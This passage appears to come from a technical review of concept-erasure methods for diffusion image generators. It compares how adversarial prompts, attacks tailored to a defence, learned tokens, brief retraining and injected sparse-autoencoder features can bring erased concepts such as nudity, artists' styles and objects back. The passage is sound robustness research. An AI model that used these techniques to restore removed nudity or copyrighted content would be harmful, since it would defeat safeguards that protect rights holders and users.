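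Cassano and colleagues also tried Ring-A-Bell, a black-box attack, which lowered UA only from 82.0% to 79.5% for SAeUron and from 97.5% to 97.0% for SAEmnesia. They take this as confirmation that SAEmnesia's advantage extends beyond white-box attacks. However, Ring-A-Bell was made for nudity and artistic styles, and they had to adapt it to objects. The adapted attack defeated none of the methods they compared, so the results could equally mean that it is weak against objects.

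Cywiński and Deja attribute SAeUron's robustness to training without labels, while Cassano and colleagues suspect that SAEmnesia is robust because it was trained with them. They reason that a concept tied firmly to one feature should be harder to disrupt. Neither explanation has much support yet. To test them, researchers would need to attack SAEs that differ only in whether they were trained with labels, keeping the number of suppressed features and the strength of the edits the same.

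### Is the object back, or is the classifier guessing?

Cywiński and Deja also saw a large drop for objects in their own tests, but they deny that the objects came back. They say the drop occurs because the classifier picks labels almost at random once the object is gone. The attack checks one picture after another and counts a success when the classifier assigns the target label, so it can succeed on a picture that contains no object.

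Simple arithmetic shows that this could have a large effect. If the classifier chose among 20 labels at random, each attempt would have a 5% chance of hitting the target. The chance of at least one hit in $n$ independent attempts is

$$1 - 0.95^{\,n}$$

which is 40% for 10 attempts and 64% for 20. The attack on SAeUron reversed 59% of the removals, and 17 or 18 random guesses would be enough for that. Real attempts aren't independent, because similar prompts produce similar pictures, and the classifier probably prefers some labels to others. But chance could still account for much of the drop.

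As evidence, Cywiński and Deja show pictures for architecture, flames, trees and statues in which the object is missing both before and after a successful attack. They also measured the CLIPScore between each picture and the name of the removed object. The average was 0.2329 before the attack and 0.2403 after successful attacks.

The CLIPScore rise of 0.0074 is small. When Tian and colleagues removed artists' styles, the average score on prompts for those artists fell by about 0.10, more than ten times as much. That experiment compared pictures with whole prompts, so the scales may not match exactly. Still, if every attack the classifier counted as successful had restored a clear, full-sized object, we would expect a larger rise, so the CLIPScore is good evidence against this most pessimistic reading.

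The average score can't show that none of the successful attacks brought the object back, because a few pictures with the object would raise it only slightly. Suppose that pictures without the object score 0.2329 and pictures with it score 0.28. The average would then reach 0.2403 if the object had returned in about 16% of the successful attacks. If the gap were only 0.03, the share would be about 25%. Cywiński and Deja compare only the two averages and give no score for base-model pictures that do contain the object, so the size of the gap is unknown.

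The small rise could also occur without any object returning, because an attack that keeps whichever picture the classifier labels a dog will tend to keep pictures that look slightly more like dogs. CLIPScore is also a poor test of whether the object has returned, because it scores the picture as a whole. A small dog in a corner might hardly change the score, while a kennel on a lawn could raise it even if the picture contains no dog.

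Other results are mixed. The attack almost always failed against SAeUron's nudity SAE, which is at the same block as its object SAE. A nudity detector can return no detections, so it is never forced to pick a label. This fits Cywiński and Deja's explanation, but SAeUron also suppressed many more features for nudity than for any object, which could account for the difference.

However, objects could plausibly return through the blocks after up.1.1, since those blocks still receive the text of the prompt and objects stayed visible even when the whole of up.1.1 was disabled. The style test also relied on a classifier that must choose a label, yet UA barely fell, so a forced choice doesn't always produce false successes. Perhaps it does so only for objects, because a picture that has lost its object may contain nothing the classifier can recognise, while a picture always has some style.

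The same guessing can inflate UA on ordinary prompts, so doubts about the classifier's results after an attack also apply to its results before one.

On current figures, SAeUron's UA under attack is between 34.2%, if every successful attack was genuine, and about 83.7%, if the classifier labelled the picture correctly by chance each time. SAEmnesia's range is 57.5% to 97.6%. The ranges overlap so much that the test doesn't establish which method is more robust, because the difference might come from how the classifier labels pictures without a recognisable object.

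People could settle whether attacked images contain the removed object. They would see images from before and after successful attacks in random order, without knowing which was which, and say whether the named object was present. They should also see base-model images with and without the object, to show how reliable their answers are. Cassano and colleagues have already recruited people to judge their methods' images, but asked them about artifacts and preferences, not whether attacked images contained the removed object.

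A model that answers questions about images could do the same job on more pictures, provided it can answer "no". Its answers would first need checking against people's, since the automatic judge of artifacts failed to detect much of the damage that people saw. Xiahou and colleagues give a similar warning about classifiers, showing pictures that get similar predictions even though a person would see more of the removed concept in some than in others.

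An easy control would be to reword the prompts at random, as many times as the attack does, and count how often the classifier labels an image as the target. If random rewording worked nearly as well as the attack, most of the drop would be due to chance.

### Attacks on text-side methods

Researchers also disagree about whether the text encoder is a good place to defend against attacks. Tian and colleagues cite earlier work in which unlearning in the text encoder was the most robust. Cassano and colleagues expect text-side methods to do worse under attack, because an adversarial prompt can exploit representations deeper in the model.

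Tian and colleagues tested ItD with the same white-box attack and report an ASR of 12.61% for nudity, compared with 21.13% for AdvUnlearn and much higher rates for MACE, ESD, UCE and FMN, the other methods they compared. They say ItD significantly outperforms existing approaches, but they leave out SalUn, SHS and EraseDiff, which all have lower rates in Cywiński and Deja's table. They also give no rate before the attack, so it's unclear how many of the successes the attack caused.

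ItD's attack success rate (ASR) of 12.61% and SAeUron's 1.40% probably come from different tests, so the gap is weak evidence that editing the U-Net is safer. Tian and colleagues seem to have used a different set of prompts for ItD, because no whole number of successes out of 142 or 143 prompts comes to 12.61%. The ASR for MACE also differs between the two papers, at 66.90% in theirs and 74.57% in Cywiński and Deja's.

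Kim and Ghadiyaram's text-side method also outperformed a negative prompt by a wider margin when the prompts were adversarial. Such prompts rarely succeeded against PEAK, which uses an SAE to train the weights. Xiahou and colleagues also train the weights with an SAE, and they report that their method resists adversarial prompts.

All these results come from teams presenting their own methods. Even the outside measurement of SAeUron comes from Cassano and colleagues, who were proposing a competing method. A neutral comparison would use the same prompts, attack and detector for the image-side and text-side methods, and make the generated images public.

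### Attacks adapted to the defence

UnlearnDiffAtk and Ring-A-Bell are both older than SAeUron, and none of the results above comes from an attack designed to evade its defence, which reverses a few features when they become active. An attacker who knows how SAeUron works would look specifically for prompts it fails to block, so resistance to a general-purpose attack gives weaker assurance than resistance to a tailored one.

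The suppression rule could also make a standard attack fail even though a successful prompt exists. A white-box search works best when small changes to the prompt cause small changes in the result, because these show whether the search is getting closer. Near the threshold of SAeUron's rule, where a feature's strength jumps, this feedback is misleading and the search may stop too early. If the search leaves the SAE out when calculating its next change, it gets no feedback about the defence.

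An adapted test would check whether a prompt can produce the concept without activating the selected features. Some prompts may be able to, because SAeUron's selected features seldom cover everything that represents an object, and the method often failed on styles that were new to its SAE. The same test would apply to patch replacement, because it acts only on patches where the features exceed the threshold.

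The obvious way to attack ItD is to target its check on the prompt, because any prompt that passes reaches the base model unedited. The check works well on celebrities' names, but the nudity test by Tian and colleagues doesn't directly show whether it can also catch wording chosen to evade it.

EraseDiff and PEAK edit the model's weights and add no separate step for an attacker to evade, so a white-box attack on either one already searches against the whole defence. SAeUron's 1.40% and EraseDiff's 2.11% are not directly comparable, because EraseDiff's test was closer to what an informed attacker would do.

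## Is the concept still inside the model?

Methods that suppress features during generation leave the concept inside the model because they don't change the base model's weights. Methods that edit the weights might remove it, but tests suggest that several of the best-known ones mostly remove the link between the concept and its name.

Researchers test whether an edited model can still draw a horse by giving it more help than an ordinary prompt, such as a half-finished picture or a few minutes of training, because nobody can tell by looking at the U-Net's weights. If a horse appears, it could have come from the model or from the help.

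### Steering away or destroying

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways an edit can stop a model from drawing a concept. Guidance-based avoidance changes where the prompt steers the picture. Destruction-based removal lowers the probability that the model draws the concept, with or without a prompt.

In the guidance formula, avoidance changes the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt, while destruction changes the prediction for the empty prompt and can leave that difference unchanged. Suppose the base model generates a horse in one of every 500 images when the prompt is empty. After pure avoidance, it would still generate horses at that rate with an empty prompt but never when prompted for one, whereas after destruction it would generate no horses, however someone ran it.

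Lu and colleagues edited Stable Diffusion v1.4 with seven methods and removed ten objects and three artists' styles. Besides UCE and two variants of ESD, they used four other methods:

- Gradient ascent trains the model to get worse at predicting pictures of the target.
- Task Vector trains a copy of the model to get better at the target, then moves the original weights the opposite way.
- RECE repeats a closed-form edit, each time searching for embeddings that still bring the concept back.
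- STEREO searches for adversarial prompts and then fine-tunes the model against them.

The table gives the preprint's figures for the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the removed concept. "Learned word" is textual inversion, which uses example pictures to find a new token vector that produces the concept. For "completion", the base model runs the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model runs the rest. For "extra noise", the sampler adds more randomness than usual at each step, and the researchers keep whichever of 24 attempts best matches the concept's name.

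| Method | Ordinary prompt | Learned word | UnlearnDiffAtk | Completion | Extra noise | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
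| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |

The unedited model's rate was 78%, and UCE comes close to that with a learned word. The three methods that resist best also do the most harm to other concepts. Gradient ascent loses about a third of the accuracy on concepts it should have kept, so some of its resistance may come from general damage to the model. But the edited model still draws those concepts in half the pictures and the target in very few, so most of the loss is specific to the target.

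A single test would have been misleading. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, RECE appears to remove the concept almost as thoroughly as gradient ascent, but a learned word brings the concept back in 58% of RECE's pictures, compared with under 1% of gradient ascent's. STEREO resists UnlearnDiffAtk best, but when it finishes pictures that the base model started, the concept appears in a fifth of them.

These tests give the model different amounts of outside help. The word learned by textual inversion can carry a lot of information, and people normally use the method to teach a model a subject it doesn't know. A picture started by the base model already has a rough layout. But models erased with gradient ascent received the same help and hardly ever drew the concept, so the help alone isn't enough. The models erased with UCE and ESD-x must have supplied much of the picture themselves.

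Extra noise carries no information about the concept, which makes it the cleanest test, although choosing the best of 24 attempts raises the rates. If ESD-u draws the concept in 1% of ordinary pictures, the chance of at least one success in 24 independent attempts is

$$1 - 0.99^{24} \approx 21\%$$

which is most of the 27.7% in the table. The extra noise may therefore have contributed little beyond more attempts. That doesn't weaken the case that ESD-u retains the concept, because a model that draws a church once in a hundred tries can still draw churches, provided the classifier is right about that one.

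Lu and colleagues also masked the middle of a picture of the concept and had the edited model fill the gap. The classifier scores are less informative than the pictures here, because the mask covers only 19% of the picture and the classifier also sees the rest. A learned word could rarely make the Task Vector model produce the erased concept, but when filling the gap, the model produced recognisable parts of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*.

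The images a model generates in place of the concept are another clue, but a weak one. If an edit destroys the model's knowledge of horses but leaves the guidance intact, a prompt for a horse should still produce something similar, perhaps a cow. Gradient ascent and Task Vector tended to produce one consistent replacement, while the ESD variants produced varied images like those from an empty prompt. However, Lu and colleagues warn that avoidance can also lead to a consistent replacement.

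Lu and colleagues conclude in the summary of their final version that most existing methods steer the model away from a concept rather than destroy it. They base this on seven methods and 13 concrete concepts. The seven don't include SalUn, SHS or EraseDiff, the three fine-tuning methods that resisted adversarial prompts best in SAeUron's comparison.

Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2025), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, worked backwards from pictures of removed concepts and found starting noise from which edited models generate high-quality images of those concepts. They conclude that the information persists in the model. But in Stable Diffusion v1.4 the starting noise is a grid of 16,384 numbers, and a grid computed from a particular picture could itself carry much of that picture.

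### Retraining for a few minutes

Anyone with the edited weights can also train them further. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, tested how quickly this restores concepts erased with ESD and UCE. They used ten objects, five painters' styles and two kinds of retraining. One, DreamBooth, ties a rare word to a handful of pictures, and people normally use it to add their own dog or face to a model. The other reverses ESD's training objective, so the model learns to move towards the concept.

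| Pictures recognised as the object | ESD | UCE |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| After removal | 0.5% | 11.2% |
| After DreamBooth | 47.0% | 58.3% |
| After reversed ESD | 76.7% | 48.8% |

In the one case Liu and Zhang timed, each kind of retraining took less than seven minutes on a single consumer graphics card. They conclude that ESD and UCE suppress concepts only superficially and leave the underlying representations largely intact.

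The first half of that conclusion is a sound warning to anyone who publishes weights. The second half doesn't follow, because DreamBooth can also add concepts that were never in a model's training data. Liu and Zhang's formal criterion has the same flaw, since it counts a concept as not truly removed if a small change to the weights and the prompt lets the model generate it again. By that standard, a model trained without any images of a certain dog would still "contain" the dog, because a few minutes of DreamBooth could add it.

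The scores for styles show that DreamBooth adds something new. CLIP similarity to the style's name averaged 0.219 for the original model and 0.093 after ESD, then rose to 0.666 after DreamBooth, three times the original value. A model that had only recovered its old ability would return to about 0.219. Retraining can also make a concept less recognisable. Golf balls were recognisable in 68.5% of pictures after UCE, but in only 15.0% after DreamBooth.

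After ESD, the reversed ESD training returned objects and styles almost exactly to their original levels. This looks like better evidence that the concepts were still inside the model, but it is unclear which model produced the noise prediction used as the training target. The symbols in the published formula indicate the original model, while according to the discussion the signal comes from the edited model. If the target came from the original model, the edited model may have relearned the concept from it.

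A suitable control would be a model whose training data never included the concept. If an edited model needed 50 training steps to draw in Van Gogh's style and the control needed 500, the edited model must have kept some information about the style. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* used such models as references for judging ordinary outputs, and they could also serve as controls in this test.

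### Putting the missing features back

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) use sparse autoencoders for a more controlled test called SAE-Audit. They keep the edited weights, the prompt and the starting noise the same and change only the activations. If an edit has weakened certain features, they restore those features and check whether the concept returns.

They applied six weight-editing methods to Stable Diffusion v1.4: ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE, MACE, SPEED and SDErasure. The 13 target concepts were four everyday objects, four painters' styles, four copyrighted characters or logos, and nudity. That makes 78 method-concept pairs. Eleven pairs had too few cases in which the original model drew the concept and the edited model didn't, which left 67 to test.

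For each concept, Shi and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that describe the same scene and differ only in the target, such as a cat in one and a dog in the other. They trained the SAEs only on the original model's activations, so the edit did not affect which features the SAEs learned. They then ran activations from the original and edited models through the same SAEs, which let them compare the two models feature by feature.

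Each feature gets a score of $A(1-R)$. $A$ is the average difference in the feature's strength between cat and dog prompts in the original model, divided by how much that difference varies. $R$ is the fraction of the average difference that remains after the edit. Suppose a whisker feature is 3.0 stronger on cat prompts in the original model and 0.3 stronger in the edited one, so $R = 0.1$. For a fur feature, the difference falls from 2.0 to 1.8, so $R = 0.9$. If $A$ is 2 for both, the whisker feature scores 1.8 and the fur feature scores 0.2. The audit selects the whisker feature because the edit weakened it more.

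The audit selects 30 features in this way and adds their original differences to the edited model's activations during generation. The reconstruction residual stays in place, so this pushes the activations in one fixed direction, by the same amount for every test prompt and patch. As a control, Shi and colleagues apply the same values to randomly chosen features. A pair counts as recovered if the selected features do significantly better than the random ones and their success rate, as judged by a strict detector, is at least 20 percentage points higher.

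The result depended heavily on which U-Net blocks were chosen for the intervention. With blocks whose response to the concept was consistent across prompts and seeds, 22 of the 67 pairs met the criterion for recovery. With blocks whose response was large compared with their usual activity, 37 did. Forty pairs met it under at least one of these rules. These were 26 of the 28 pairs for objects and nudity but only 14 of the 39 for styles and copyrighted content.

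The next table shows average success rates under the second rule, along with other ways of choosing the push:

| What the audit adds | Objects | Styles | Copyrighted | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Features the edit weakened | 68% | 24% | 17% | 66% |
| Features chosen by SAeUron's score | 62% | 22% | 20% | 21% |
| Full difference, without an SAE | 20% | 37% | 4% | 18% |
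| Another concept's features | 4% | 9% | 1% | 0% |
| Random features | 4% | 1% | 1% | 5% |

Random features and another concept's features brought back almost nothing, so the direction has to match the concept, and a disturbance of similar size isn't enough. Shi and colleagues also tried the features that had survived the edit, under the first rule for choosing blocks. In almost every pair, these worked no better than the weakened features.

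None of ESD-u's pairs recovered under the first rule, but five did under the second, so how thorough its edit appeared depended partly on where the audit intervened. ESD-u changed only layers outside cross-attention, and such an edit might be expected to go deeper than one inside the cross-attention layers, which bring the text into the picture.

### What the push brings with it

Shi and colleagues don't claim that recovery proves the concept was still there, since the direction comes from the original model and carries information about the target. They found that the push can produce the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it, as SAeUron's style features did with an empty prompt. Shi and colleagues leave three explanations open:

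- The edit weakened the model's response to the concept, and the push strengthens it again.
- The edit blocked one route to the concept, and the push goes around the block.
- The edited model builds the concept from the information in the push.

The model kept its ability to draw the concept in the first two cases, but may have lost it in the third. A push that is identical on every patch can't contain the outline of a cat, so if a whole cat appears in the right place, the edited model must have supplied the cat's shape. But the push alone could produce a texture such as fur.

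This makes the choice of detector important, and a detector may count a fragment as the whole concept. Some pictures that counted as successes showed cat fur without a cat. In several bicycle pictures, repeated frames replaced the person specified in the prompt. Of the 40 recovered pairs, 31 also met a CLIP-embedding criterion for keeping the scene, but meeting it doesn't confirm that the right concept came back. All five recovered pairs for Seurat met it, but in the two that Shi and colleagues checked further, the result was sensitive to whether "pointillism" was available as a competing label.

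The test scenes weren't fully independent either. Results on them influenced how Shi and colleagues built the direction and defined the scene criterion, and some of the later runs reused scenes they had already inspected. The count of 40 also uses the better of two results on the same scenes. For each concept, the scenes came from only four prompts about one kind of setting, with ten seeds per prompt. Shi and colleagues therefore call the whole comparison exploratory.

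A fresh test of cats removed with UCE fixed the intervention before generating any pictures. The detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures (15%) with the intervention, and in 0 of 48 with random features. This is far below the 76% for cats and UCE in the main comparison, and it misses the 20-point criterion. Still, a split of 7 to 0 is unlikely to be chance, so the effect is probably real but much smaller than the main comparison suggests.

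Human judgments were more favourable. Three people rated a sample for the same pair, and 10 of 20 pictures had both a recognisable cat and the scene the prompt described, compared with 1 of 20 for random features. A strict detector may therefore miss some real recoveries, although the sample was small, with 20 pictures for one concept and one method.

There is very little evidence from FLUX.1-schnell, a newer generator. Shi and colleagues tried to bring back English springer spaniels after an edit called Double Projections. The detector counted 11 of 48 pictures as successes, compared with 8 of 48 for random features, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

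### When recovery fails

A failed recovery doesn't show that the concept is gone, because a better steering direction might still recover it. For example, the selected features brought back Van Gogh's style in at most 15% of pictures with any method. But when Shi and colleagues added the full difference between the two kinds of prompt, without an SAE, the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner returned.

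The choice of features can matter just as much for objects. In another test of cats removed with UCE, features chosen by SAeUron's score succeeded in 21 of 48 pictures, while the audit's own selection succeeded in 8 of 48. Both sets were tested at the same blocks with pushes of equal size. The low rate in the fresh test may therefore reflect a poor choice of features and be a poor measure of how much of the cat concept remained in the model.

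General damage to the model can also make recovery fail, so an audit should check that the edited model still responds normally when pushed towards a concept that wasn't removed.

A model that never learned the concept would be a good control for retraining, but it is less useful here. A separately trained model would probably represent its concepts with different directions, so pushing its activations along a direction taken from the original model would mean little, and a failure to produce the concept would be uninformative.

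Evidence that a concept is still in the model is therefore more convincing when several kinds of help bring it back than when only one does. After UCE, erased objects return when the model is given a learned word, an image started by the base model, light retraining or injected features. They even appear occasionally with ordinary prompts. This would be hard to explain if UCE had destroyed them. Gradient ascent is the method most likely to have destroyed concepts, but Shi and colleagues didn't audit it, and it heavily damages other concepts. For most copyrighted characters and logos, it is still unclear whether the concept remains in the model.

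### Auditing a model unlearned with SAE features

Shi and colleagues did not audit any model unlearned with SAE features. All six unlearning methods they audited edit weights without an SAE, and they used SAeUron only as another way to choose which features to inject.

For SAeUron, the audit would show little about whether the model retains the concept, because SAeUron doesn't change the model's weights. A push applied after the edited block could still show how easily the rest of the network can produce the concept despite the suppression.

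Auditing PEAK would be more informative because it changes the model's weights. The audit would need a new SAE, because PEAK's training directly suppresses the features of the old one.
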